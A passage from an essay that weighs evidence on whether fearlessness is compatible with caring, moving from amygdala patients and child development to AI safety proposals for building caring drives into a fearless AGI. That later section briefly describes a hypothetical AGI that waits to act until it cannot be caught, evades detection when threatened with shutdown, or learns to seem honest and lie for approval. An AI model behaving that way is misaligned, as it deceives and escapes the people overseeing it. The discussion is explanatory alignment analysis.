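No president filled in the PPI, so the researchers estimated fearless dominance from general personality traits, and the result may mean little more than that calm, outgoing presidents do well. The experts also knew how each presidency had turned out, and someone who admires Franklin Roosevelt's record may remember him as calmer and more commanding than he was. With only 42 presidents, a correlation has to reach about .30 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only fairly strong relationships.

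Research that doesn't involve past presidents also links boldness to good outcomes. Weiss and colleagues cite studies connecting it with skill at recognising emotions and with experts' descriptions of a healthy personality. But *Psychopathic boldness* notes that boldness also has a moderate to large relationship with grandiose narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance.

Evidence that bold people have good outcomes does little to settle the dispute, because both sides predict it. A more useful study would test whether boldness still brings success to people who are also callous, and examine what happens to those who work for them. The presidents study could hardly do that, because its sample would have to include many callous presidents.

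### How the results bear on each meaning of "core"

The best evidence concerns whether boldness distinguishes psychopaths from other people and whether the harm they do depends on it. The findings on these two questions support opposite conclusions about whether boldness is a core feature.

| Prediction | Result | Meaning of "core" it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Bold people score higher on other psychopathy measures | Weakly on the PCL-R; .39 on other measures, some with similar items | Typical of psychopaths |
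| Professionals see boldness as psychopathic | Yes when combined with other traits, but less so than meanness | Typical of psychopaths, as professionals picture them |
| Boldness adds to PCL-R scores but not to antisocial personality disorder | Yes, by 5–6% of the variance; little sign of it in women | Distinguishes psychopaths |
| Bold boys become more antisocial | No, in one long-term study that estimated boldness indirectly | Causes psychopathy |
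| Boldness makes impulsive people more harmful | Not in the largest study; a few positive results for predatory behaviour | Needed for the harm |
| Extreme boldness is harmful in itself | No good evidence | Needed for the harm |
| Boldness goes with success | Yes, though the presidents study is weak evidence | None, since both sides expect it |

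## Whether a person without fear can still care about others

In Lykken's theory, the primary psychopath lacks a conscience because he lacks fear. If low fear is sufficient for callousness, everyone with very little fear will be callous. If it is necessary, nobody with ordinary fear will be callous. It may also be neither and only make callousness more likely. Studies of prisoners can't easily separate these possibilities, because psychopathic men differ from other people in much more than fear. A cleaner test is to study someone who has lost the capacity for fear through disease.

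### The patient S.M.

The best-studied person without fear is a woman known as S.M. She has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that, according to Science News, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain in late childhood. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. In earlier laboratory tests she had shown weak conditioned sweating and an abnormal startle reflex, the two measures researchers have used most often to study fear in psychopathy.

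In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) describe trying to frighten her. They first took her to an exotic pet shop, because she had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders. She held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times if she could touch one of the bigger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they might bite. She also had to be stopped from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

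At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors and startled one of the "monsters" by poking it in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout. She also felt little or no fear during ten frightening film clips, though she laughed at happy clips and shouted in revulsion at disgusting ones.

Feinstein and colleagues then gave her a handheld computer that prompted her three times a day to rate 50 emotion words. Over three months and 156 sets of ratings, she consistently gave the lowest possible score to only six words: "afraid", "scared", "fearful", "nervous", "guilty" and "ashamed".

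The last two are relevant to Lykken's view that people avoid wrongdoing partly because they fear their own guilt. But someone who has done nothing wrong for three months would also report no guilt. Feinstein and colleagues did not collect diaries from healthy people, so nobody knows how unusual her ratings were.

She shows little sign of lacking a conscience. She lives in a poor and dangerous area, where people have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, but she has never been convicted of a crime. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger, and she walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend.

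Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues (2018) measured her psychopathic traits directly in *Potential effects of severe bilateral amygdala damage on psychopathic personality features*. The team, which included Patrick, first published the case report online in 2016. The table compares her scores with those of the general population.

| Trait | S.M.'s score |
|---|---|
| Self-reported fear | Very low |
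| Self-control | Low |
| Heroic behaviour | Raised |
| Coldheartedness | Not raised |
| Meanness | Not raised |

S.M. therefore has very little fear and poor self-control, yet she isn't callous. If those traits were the main components of psychopathy, the combination ought to be dangerous. Lilienfeld and colleagues conclude that a severe lack of fear may not be enough to produce the full condition, though it could still be necessary. Her case can't settle whether it is necessary, because only a callous person with ordinary fear would show that it isn't.

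Her questionnaire answers may make her look better than she is, but two experienced clinical psychologists also interviewed her without knowing anything about her condition. *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* reports that they saw a normal range of emotion and no psychiatric disorder, although she described traumatic events with remarkable detachment and seemed to have little sense of danger.

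### What one patient can show

A single exception, such as S.M., is enough to refute the claim that every fearless person is callous, but only if that person really is fearless. Elizabeth Phelps, who studies emotion, had reservations about whether S.M. is. In National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear*, she says that her own team had studied other patients with severe damage to the amygdala, and they felt fear in their normal lives. She suggests that the age at which the damage occurred might explain why S.M. differs from them. S.M. also has some damage elsewhere in her brain.

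S.M. can still feel at least one kind of fear. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues had her and two other patients with the same disease breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked. Her amygdala damage seems to prevent fear of things in the outside world, such as snakes and men with knives. That is the kind of fear that matters in Lykken's theory, since a child who has done wrong is afraid of his parents.

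Her age when the disease struck is a more serious limitation. Feinstein found that she could remember being frightened, but only in childhood, before the damage. She may have formed her conscience in the ordinary way, with the help of fear, and kept it after the fear was gone. Lykken thought that most adults obey rules out of habit, so he would not have expected the loss of fear to make her start stealing at twelve. Her case is good evidence that an adult can care about people without feeling fear, but much weaker evidence about how a child learns to care.

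Other patients suggest that her case is not unique. Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017), in *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior*, studied 40-year-old identical twins with the same disease. The sisters played a computer game in which they collected tokens worth money while a predator that could take all their tokens waited in a corner. Healthy women stayed closer to safety when they had more to lose, but this tendency was much weaker in the twins. Neither twin met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder, although Korn and colleagues did not measure callousness.

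### Generosity after damage to part of the amygdala

Evidence from five people with more limited damage seems to suggest the opposite. Urbach-Wiethe disease had damaged only the basolateral part of their amygdala, on both sides of the brain. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, compared them with 16 healthy people from similar backgrounds.

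Each participant chose eight people, ranging from the person they felt closest to (1) to a random stranger (100), and decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. Everyone gave less as the distance grew, but the patients gave less overall and their generosity fell more steeply. The researchers explain in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that the patients were still willing to help those closest to them. Kalenscher and colleagues had predicted something like this. They think people can be kind without the basolateral amygdala but need it to adjust their kindness to how close they feel to someone.

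The result makes it harder to argue from S.M.'s case that the amygdala has nothing to do with care. It is weaker evidence about the role of fear, because people with this partial damage are not fearless. In 2012, David Terburg, Jack van Honk and colleagues found that such people were unusually vigilant for fearful faces. In a later brain-scanning study, *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception*, five of these patients looked at threatening faces and bodies. Some of their brain regions were less active than in healthy people, and others were more active. If anything, the less generous patients may have been more sensitive to threat than the people they were compared with.

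In an earlier experiment, *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues reported that people with this damage handed over more money than healthy people in a trust game, in which a player gives money to a partner who may or may not return a share of the profit. Such an investment isn't quite a gift, because the player may get money back, and a person can also invest too much because he is slow to notice that others are cheating him. Rosenberger et al. had five patients play repeatedly with one trustworthy partner and one untrustworthy one, and the patients failed to adjust to the difference.

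*Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 patients with amygdala damage on one side, 22 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 24 healthy people. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of children, participants chose whether to share the child's feelings or just describe the child's appearance. Most people find that sharing feelings takes more effort, so the choice gives some idea of how willing they are to do it.

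The patients with amygdala damage chose to share the child's feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for the other patients and 52% for the healthy people. These differences could easily be due to chance. The patients with amygdala damage also rated the sharing task as less unpleasant than either comparison group did, and their PPI scores, where available, were no higher.

With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, so it might have missed a moderate loss of empathy. Damage on one side also leaves the other amygdala working, and nobody showed that these patients were less afraid than other people. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a simple link between amygdala damage and coldness than against one between fearlessness and coldness.

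### Fearless toddlers and their mothers

These patients can't show how a child with little fear develops a conscience, or fails to. Kochanska studied that question in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children with Different Temperaments* (1997), which followed about 100 children in Iowa from age two or three to age five. At the start, she measured how fearful they were by watching how they reacted to unfamiliar and mildly scary things, and by asking their mothers. She also observed how the mothers got the children to obey, how responsive the mothers were, and how secure the children's attachment to them was.

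When the children were four and five, Kochanska tested their conscience. In some tests, a child was left alone with a game that was almost impossible to win without cheating. In others, children responded to stories about moral dilemmas.

The predictors of a strong conscience depended on the child's temperament. Among the fearful children, gentle discipline predicted a strong conscience. Their mothers reasoned and persuaded, and rarely threatened. Kochanska's explanation is that a fearful child becomes slightly anxious as soon as his mother is displeased, which is enough to make him take in what she says, whereas harsher discipline would frighten him so much that he noticed little else.

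Gentle discipline made no such difference to the fearless children, presumably because it didn't worry them. Among them, those with a secure attachment or a responsive mother developed a stronger conscience. A fearless boy who enjoys his mother's company may put the toys away to keep things pleasant between them, and come to see her rules as his own.

Fowles and Kochanska found much the same pattern in 2000 when they sorted children by how much they sweated instead of by how fearful they seemed. Among the children who sweated little, secure attachment was again the better predictor of conscience. The measure matters because weak sweating is central to the evidence on psychopathic adults.

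These results support Lykken's optimism about skilful parents, though warmth mattered more than clever use of praise. They also show that fear is not the only route to a conscience. But Kochanska didn't assign children to warm or cold mothers. Parents and children share genes, and a naturally affectionate toddler is easier to be warm with. Her fearless children were also only the less fearful members of an ordinary group, and few can have been as fearless as Lykken's Mike, let alone S.M.

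Kochanska's work bears most directly on what Lykken called conscientiousness, and less directly on whether fearless children grow up to be callous. A child who doesn't cheat when left alone has accepted a rule, but he may not be concerned about anyone.

### Little fear and little pleasure in closeness

In *The Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) Model and the Development of Callous-Unemotional Traits* (2019), Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner propose that callous-unemotional traits develop in children who are unusually insensitive to threat and also get unusually little reward from being close to others. Children with these traits, which are the childhood counterpart of meanness, show little guilt, empathy or concern for other people's feelings.

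In the model, low fear and low enjoyment of company each remove a different reason to treat people well. A toddler who bites another child usually gets an angry look from an adult and then loses a playmate. The look has little effect on a child who isn't easily frightened, though he may still miss the playmate, while a child who doesn't much enjoy company may not miss the playmate but is still upset by the look. If neither consequence bothers a child, he has little reason to stop biting and few chances to learn how it affects the other child.

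The model explains why fearlessness and coldness can be unrelated, as they were in Lilienfeld and Andrews's student sample, and why S.M., who plainly enjoys other people, is not callous. It is also more specific than Patrick's suggestion that harsh treatment turns low fear into meanness, because a child might find closeness unrewarding even in a loving family.

An adoption study published before the model provides some of the best evidence for it. In *Heritable Temperament Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviour*, Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adopted children, their biological mothers and their adoptive families. Because the biological mothers hadn't raised the children, a resemblance between mother and child probably reflected genes or pregnancy, not parenting.

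Fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless children, and these children were later more callous. Biological mothers who were less affectionate towards other people also had more callous children. The model predicts that this link runs through the children's own lack of affection, but the researchers could not show that it did. The link between fearlessness and callousness was weaker when the adoptive mother was warm and encouraging. This supports Kochanska's conclusion more strongly than her own data do, because an adoptive mother's warmth cannot have come from genes she shared with the child.

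Wagner, Waller and colleagues (2020) tested the other half of the model by having roughly 600 young twins copy an adult, whose actions were either useful for getting a toy to work or pointless. Children copy pointless actions mainly to be like the other person, so a child who gets little from closeness should skip them. The two-year-olds who copied fewer pointless actions were more callous a year later, but how much they copied useful actions did not predict callousness.

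In a larger test, Yael Paz and colleagues (2024) used data on nearly 12,000 American children aged 9 to 12. They found that insensitivity to threat and low interest in closeness were each associated with more callous-unemotional traits. The two also interacted, so that parents reported especially high levels of these traits in children who had both.

The model predicts the interaction, but the separate links count slightly against its strongest form, in which callousness requires both deficits. If that were true, a fearless child who loved company should be no more callous than anyone else. The evidence fits better with two risk factors whose combination is worse than either alone.

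Secondary psychopaths, who are anxious, are another difficulty. Researchers have described a similar group among callous young people, often with a history of maltreatment. Anxiety isn't the same as a quick response to danger, so some of these people might still have weak fear. They might also be less callous than they look because they have learned to shut off painful feelings. But unless one of those explanations holds for nearly all of them, low fear isn't necessary for callousness.

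Marsh questions how much parents matter. In *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, she cites heritability estimates of .43 to .71 for callous-unemotional traits, and evidence that among children who already have these traits, the quality of parenting is only weakly related to how badly they behave. Neither finding rules out an effect of parental warmth. A highly heritable trait can still respond to an unusual environment. The parenting evidence concerns antisocial behaviour in children who are already callous, whereas Kochanska studied how a conscience first forms.

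### Recognising fear in other people

The psychologist Abigail Marsh has a different reason for thinking that fear matters to caring. People normally understand another person's fear partly by drawing on their own. Someone who hardly feels fear will therefore be slow to recognise it in a face or voice, and won't know what the other person is going through. He will have less reason to comfort a frightened child, or to stop when he is the one frightening her.

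Marsh's review quotes a bank robber Hare interviewed. The robber had noticed that tellers shook and that one had vomited on the banknotes. He supposed she was "pretty messed up inside" but could not think why. When Hare asked how he would feel with a gun pointed at him, he described what he would do, such as handing over the money or looking for a way to get the upper hand. Two of the young people with psychopathic traits in Marsh's own research said they had never felt fear.

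*Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* summarises a related theory by the psychologist James Blair about how other people's distress could shape a child's conscience. It differs from Lykken's because the important fear is the victim's. Most children find another person's fear or sadness unpleasant. When a boy pushes his sister, her frightened face works as a punishment, and he learns to dislike pushing her. In the changing-room example, a child who learned this way would be the boy who feels bad because he imagines the owner searching for the phone. A psychopathic child doesn't make this connection, so aggression remains an easy way to get what he wants.

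Marsh has compared S.M. with psychopathic people. According to Georgetown University's *Psychology Professor Examines Relation of Fear, Empathy*, neither S.M. nor psychopathic people can predict when others will be afraid, but S.M. judges that it is wrong to frighten people, while psychopathic people fail to see this. Marsh accepts that difficulty in empathising with fear "doesn't automatically make a person psychopathic". She thinks timing explains the difference, because psychopathic people have had amygdala problems since very early childhood.

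That explanation is reasonable, but it saves the argument by turning it into a claim about learning. In this version, a child needs to feel fear to learn why other people's fear matters, but an adult who has learned this no longer needs to feel it. To test this claim, researchers would need someone whose amygdala had never worked and whose upbringing was otherwise ordinary.

S.M.'s understanding of other people's fear may also be better than the comparison suggests. After watching the film clips, she told Feinstein's team that most people would probably find them scary, although she did not. She could evidently work out from general knowledge what she couldn't feel, as a nurse who has never given birth can work out what a woman in labour feels.

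The link between the amygdala and recognising fear is also weaker than Marsh's argument requires. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found in 2005 that S.M. could recognise a fearful face as well as anyone if they told her to look at the eyes, which she usually didn't do. Mark Dadds and colleagues found the same effect in boys with callous traits in 2006. If telling the boys where to look can remove the problem, they can recognise fear but don't look for it. This resembles Newman's finding that psychopathic prisoners react normally to a threat when the task draws their attention to it.

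People with psychopathic traits also have trouble recognising emotions in others that they feel normally themselves. *Psychopathy to Altruism* describes pooled results from 26 studies in which they were worse at recognising every basic emotion, including happiness, but especially fear and sadness. PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear specific reductions in brain activity* covers a study in which prisoners chose the right face for a person in a picture. The more psychopathic prisoners did worse when the answer was fear, sadness or happiness, but their brain activity was reduced only for fear. A lack of fear could explain why fear is harder for them to recognise than other emotions, but it cannot explain why they have trouble recognising happiness.

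### Mean people, bold people and faces

If Marsh is right that people with little fear are less responsive to fear in others, bold people should respond weakly to frightened faces. Researchers have tested this by recording the N170, an electrical brain signal that occurs about 170 milliseconds after a person sees a face. Spivey and Drislane (2024), in *Meanness and affective processing*, pooled nine studies with 1,131 participants. People higher in meanness had a smaller N170 when they looked at fearful faces, with a correlation of .18. Boldness and disinhibition were not significantly related to the signal.

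The correlation of .18 is small, accounting for about 3% of the variance, and Spivey and Drislane found it only for fearful faces, not for angry or happy ones. Marsh and Blair would expect this pattern in callous people. But a more recent experiment found that the effect was not specific to fear. Dolan (2025) reports in *A core trait of psychopathy has a strange link* that Victoria Branchadell and colleagues showed 119 Spanish students fearful, angry, happy and neutral faces. Students high in meanness had a smaller N170 to all of these faces, but not to scrambled pictures without a face. Boldness and disinhibition again made no difference.

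Meanness may therefore involve a weak interest in faces of any kind, which would fit Waller and Wagner's idea of a person who gets little from other people. The students may also have been paying less attention, since they only had to watch the pictures. Nobody asked them to name the emotions, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller signal made anyone worse at recognising fear.

The results for boldness count against the idea that a fearless temperament dulls the response to other people's fear, but they don't refute it, because a bold person need not be especially fearless. Startle recordings give Marsh some support. In the study of the general population that separated attention from emotion, people high in meanness reported less empathy, and PsyPost's *Brain responses reveal why certain psychopathic traits inhibit empathy* adds that their blinks were weaker when they had been looking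 at a distressing picture for four and a half seconds. So a weak defensive reaction and lower empathy do occur together, but in people high in meanness, and their reaction could be weak because the suffering in the picture didn't trouble them.

### Heroes and kidney donors

Another way to ask whether fearlessness and care can go together is to study people who take risks for others. Lykken thought that heroes and psychopaths shared a temperament, but hardly anyone had tested the idea before Patton, Smith and Lilienfeld (2017) took it up in *Psychopathy and Heroism in First Responders*. They gave questionnaires to 138 first responders, such as firefighters and paramedics, and 104 other people. In both groups, bolder and more fearless people reported more heroic acts and more altruism. The first responders scored higher than the others on boldness, fearlessness, heroism and altruism.

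They also scored higher on psychopathy overall and admitted to more misconduct at work, so their psychopathic traits were not limited to fearlessness. Heroic acts also depend on opportunity, which firefighters have more often than accountants. People who like to think of themselves as fearless may also remember themselves as more heroic than they were. Still, the bolder people reported more altruism, whereas they should have reported less if low fear were enough to destroy concern for others.

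Marsh told National Geographic (2018) that everyday kindness may just follow social custom, or help relatives and people who can return the favour. To study altruism, she therefore chose people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The donors couldn't tell her much about why they had done it. Some credited their parents, but when she asked whether their siblings were the same, most said not at all.

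In 2014, Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 of these donors and 20 other people (summary reproduced in Bownds, 2014). The donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more strongly to fearful faces. Those with a stronger response were also better at recognising fear. Researchers had reported the opposite on each of these measures in psychopathic people, and Marsh takes this as evidence that psychopathy and extraordinary altruism are two ends of a single range.

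The findings on kidney donors and first responders are compatible if sensitivity to one's own danger is different from sensitivity to other people's fear. Marsh's scans measured the second. A kidney donor has months to think about a stranger's illness and can be as nervous as anyone about the operation. A firefighter must act within seconds, so being less frightened by the flames may help him reach a child sooner, but he still has to care about the child.

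Scheffer and colleagues warn against inferring from the donor study that people with a damaged amygdala must be selfish. S.M., for example, gave away her coat even though she had no working amygdala.

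## Whether caring would survive in an AGI built without fear

S.M. felt fear as a child and lost it to a disease, but the designer of an artificial mind could leave fear out from the start. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has spent years studying which drives such a mind should have. He writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn as the human brain does, with a built-in reward function to steer it. Nobody has built one, so every claim about how it would behave is conjecture. It would also differ from today's chatbots, which run on language models that learn mainly from human writing, so a conclusion about one kind of system may be false for the other.

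Fear might support caring in people in four ways. It might hold them back when they expect punishment, help them develop a conscience, give them the feeling they use to understand someone else's fear, and raise their arousal so that other people seem to matter. An AGI would need fear only if at least one of these effects could not be produced without it.

### Caring as part of a reward function

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, learns nearly all its contents from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. These drives correspond to the reward function in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function is code that assigns positive or negative numbers to events, and programmers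 can write it however they like.

Concern for others is hard to write as an innate drive. A fixed circuit in the brainstem can detect a face or a voice, but it has no concept of divorce, so it is unclear how it could react to the news that a friend's marriage is ending. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that the circuit makes use of what people have learned about their own feelings. Suppose a man sees his friend Zoe:

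1. Innate detectors respond to her face or voice.
2. For a fraction of a second, his brain stops attending to the sensations of his own body.
3. The part of his cortex that normally represents his own feelings settles on whatever fits what he knows about Zoe.
4. Circuits that learned to read his displeasure now read hers.
5. Because he regards her as a friend, her displeasure produces a negative reward in him.

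In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls this signal Sympathy Reward. It makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. When Zoe is thinking about the man, the same circuit produces Approval Reward, which makes him want her to like and admire him. He can get both rewards just by imagining her reaction, and Byrnes thinks this is how Approval Reward grows into pride and a wish to follow social norms.

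He would want something like both rewards in an AGI. With Sympathy Reward alone, the AGI might try to maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward should counteract this, because people take pride in respecting what others want.

Neither reward is defined in terms of fear, so on this account a fearless agent could have both. The account is a hypothesis, though. Byrnes is confident about some parts of it, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where in the brain most of them would be.

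### Restraint through expected punishment

The boy who found a phone in the changing room weighed what he could gain against the punishment he feared. A reinforcement learner can make a similar comparison without fear. If an action has usually lost it 40 points, it predicts a loss of 40 and chooses something else. It doesn't matter that the number is negative, because adding 40 points to every option would leave their order unchanged.

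The human brain may treat losses differently from gains. In 2004, James Blair and colleagues showed people a series of numbers and let them learn by trial and error whether pressing a key for each one won or lost points. The psychopathic participants learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the others did, but they pressed more often for the losing ones, and larger losses did not make them more careful. An engineer who copied the brain closely might copy this weakness too, though reinforcement learning doesn't require it.

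A more serious defect of this kind of restraint is that it depends on the chance of being caught. With a gain of 10 and a punishment of 40, the boy with normal fear takes the phone once that chance falls below 1 in 4. Making him ten times as fearful only lowers the threshold to 1 in 40. A boy may never get an opportunity that safe, but a patient and very capable AGI could wait for one or create it.

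Byrnes makes this argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If a ruthless AGI is merely averse to being caught, he writes, it "will just wait until it has a really good plan". Margaret Crable's University of Southern California (USC) article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* similarly warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could just encourage it to evade detection.

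Crable also says that human sociopaths, unlike AI, at least fear repercussions for themselves. Lykken would have disputed this for primary psychopaths. The experiments support a view between these two, suggesting that fear in psychopathy is somewhat weakened but not absent. Whatever fear primary psychopaths have does not make them considerate, which is to be expected if fear of punishment is different from concern for others.

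Byrnes tests the distinction on himself, in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist concludes that his honesty depends on some risk of exposure, and that an AGI clever enough to remove the risk would lie freely. The optimist points out that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet will happily annoy people by publicly disagreeing with them if he is sure he is right. On this view, he is afraid of failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being.

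Byrnes mostly sides with the optimist, but he thinks such motives would survive a huge imbalance of power only if the AGI's designers set them up correctly. One person's introspection is weak evidence for that. His pessimist also observes that people often behave badly when nobody can check their power, and pride does not reliably stop them.

### Teaching a conscience

Kochanska's work suggests that a warm relationship can help a fearless child develop a conscience, as gentle discipline does for a fearful child. Approval Reward could play a similar role in an AGI, because the AGI would tend to adopt the standards of people whose good opinion it valued.

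One could object that an AGI with Approval Reward would still feel fear, because Approval Reward makes disapproval unpleasant and an agent that expects disapproval will act to avoid it. Lykken, who thought that people fear their own guilt, might well have said that such an AGI had a conscience because it was afraid. He would be right if any expectation of something unpleasant counts as fear, but then hardly any agent that learns from penalties is fearless. S.M. lost a narrower kind of fear, the fear of outside dangers, and nothing in Byrnes's account suggests that an AGI would need that kind to care about approval.

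A harder problem is making sure the AGI learns the right lesson from approval. Suppose it wants the approval of a man called Hugh, who is pleased when it is honest but also when it only seems honest. Seeming honest wins his approval whether or not the AGI is honest, so Byrnes expects it to learn to make a good impression before it learns to be good, and to end up lying and cheating for praise. Fear of Hugh's anger wouldn't help, because his anger also depends on what he notices.

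Byrnes prefers a route that starts from something the agent already likes. In his example, Bob loves the taste of wine, comes to admire other wine enthusiasts, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. Similarly, an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire clear and truthful explanations, and take pride in giving them. Byrnes thinks his own honesty developed this way.

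This route does not depend on fear, but it may not work. Byrnes is unsure of the mechanism even in people, and his pessimistic side compares the plan to a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated device for a simple task. The plan would also produce honesty more directly than kindness. A scrupulously honest AGI could tell a patient that she is dying without wanting to comfort her, so it would still need Sympathy Reward.

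### Understanding another person's fear

In Byrnes's circuit, the parts that read another person's feelings first learn by reading one's own. This would explain how people could use their own fear to understand fear in others, as Marsh argues they do. Byrnes worries that leaving any major human emotion out of an AGI could break this simulation of other people's feelings. He raised the problem because he would like to omit spite, but the same reasoning applies to fear. He reluctantly suggested that an AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

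A fearless AGI would probably begin by guessing badly at how others feel. Byrnes notes that people tend to assume others feel as they would in the same situation, so they may push a friend into something that only they would enjoy. An AGI with S.M.'s temperament might take a terrified child through a haunted house as a treat. But it could learn from the child's screams that it had guessed wrong.

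Sympathy Reward also depends on whether the other person seems to feel good or bad, not on which bad feeling they have. An AGI that disliked failure or confusion would have some displeasure of its own to learn from. If it also learned that screaming people usually feel bad, the circuit might work without fear. Nobody has tested this, and displeasure learned from failed calculations may be a poor guide to another person's terror.

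In his 2026 notes, Byrnes considers an AGI with no human-like emotions at all. By watching people, for example in online videos, it would form concepts of their emotions to predict what they would do. Engineers would then find those concepts inside the system, label them and connect them to the reward function. He leans towards this approach but sees a dilemma. If the engineers stop updating the labels, the AGI's ideas may change until the labels no longer mean what they did. If they keep updating the labels, the AGI may reach unfamiliar situations in which the labels reward the wrong thing. He also isn't sure whether the route through pride would work in a system without human-like feelings.

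Leaving fear out might even have an advantage. The 2024 sketch includes a possible "drive to feel feared", which makes another person's fear or submission rewarding and leads people to seek dominance. This drive depends on detecting other people's fear through the same kind of simulation, so an AGI that could not simulate fear might not develop it. Engineers who labelled the concept of fear by hand would have to avoid rewarding the AGI for causing fear.

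### Arousal and the people who matter

Most people react more strongly to their boss's feelings than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally. Byrnes attributes this to a brief jump in bodily arousal when someone notices a person who seems important. In his model, the size of the jump multiplies the social rewards.

He uses this to explain sociopathy, his word for the cold type of psychopathy. He conjectures that its root cause is low arousal, which shrinks Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leaves hunger and most other drives at full strength. A sociopath would then want food as much as anyone does, but a friend's tears would bother them only slightly.

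Low arousal differs from low fear because excitement, affection and surprise also raise arousal, so a person could lack fear while still reacting strongly to other people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hungry man is eating lunch when a friend falls over and calls for help, and a growling dog stands between them. He can finish his lunch if he ignores her, but he is then exposed to her distress and disapproval. Helping her ends both, but he gives up the lunch and has to face the dog. Low arousal multiplies the two negative social rewards, her distress and her disapproval, by 0.2.

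| | Ordinary man | No fear | Low arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's distress | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Friend's disapproval | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Lunch | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Total if he keeps eating | −9 | −9 | +3 |
| Total if he helps, with the dog there | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Total if he helps, without the dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the dog keeps the ordinary man from helping. The fearless man helps anyway, like one of Lykken's heroes. The man with low arousal keeps eating instead of helping, whether or not there is a dog. If Byrnes is right, an AGI built without fear would resemble the fearless man, provided its designers kept the multiplier for other people high.

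The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Weak sweating before a shock fits it, but the normal sweating in the 1970 money experiment and the 1993 picture experiment suggests that psychopathic men's arousal is not low in every situation. Byrnes's 2024 sketch also raises the possibility, which he calls more elegant, that arousal amplifies everything good or bad. If so, low arousal should dull a sociopath's enjoyment of lunch as well as his sympathy, and the model would no longer explain why he is callous in particular.

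Fear may also contribute to the multiplier. Byrnes suggests that people react more strongly to someone tall because a tall person could beat them up, and to anyone with the power to change their lives. If engineers copied this rule, an AGI that nobody could harm might treat everybody as unimportant. Engineers could instead write code that recognises people and assigns them all a high value.

A very high value could backfire, though. Sympathy Reward makes other people's suffering unpleasant, and people can escape the unpleasantness by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't count. Byrnes thinks several things stop people from always doing this, including anxiety, which pulls their attention back to the problem, and the wish to be seen as compassionate. The role of anxiety here is the clearest example in his account of something close to fear helping people to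 care. An AGI without anxiety would need some other way of keeping its attention on a person in trouble.

### Giving an AI something to lose

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators would reject the idea that an invulnerable machine could care. In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building machines that track their own health through internal variables and try to keep those variables in balance. According to Crable, Damasio has patented the idea, in which harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. He told her that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

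*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which Damasio co-wrote, gives the fullest argument for this view. An agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to keep its options open, because a dead agent has none. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, and cooperation usually widens them more than conflict does. A vulnerable agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to keep others safe and able to act. Because it is part of the world it is trying to predict, it may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

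Under the first part of this argument, the agent has a reason to protect people only as long as it needs them. An AGI that depends on a human mechanic has good reason to keep her alive, but it would lose that reason if it could build its own mechanics. The argument would then rely mostly on its more speculative part, the idea that the self can expand to include others.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version of the proposal in simulation. One agent, the possessor, controlled all the food. At every step it could eat or pass food to a partner who had no other supply. Each agent's energy was either high or low, with a 1 in 10 chance of dropping at each step, and the possessor's basic drive was to keep its own energy high. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

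| What affected the possessor | Did it learn to keep the partner fed? |
|---|---|
| Only its own energy | No |
| Its own energy, while it could also see the partner's | No |
| Its own energy plus half the partner's need | Yes |
| The same, while it could also see the partner's energy | Yes, and it passed food more often when the partner needed it |

The possessor shared only when the programmers made its partner's need part of its own. It was vulnerable in all four versions, and in the second it could detect exactly when its partner was starving.

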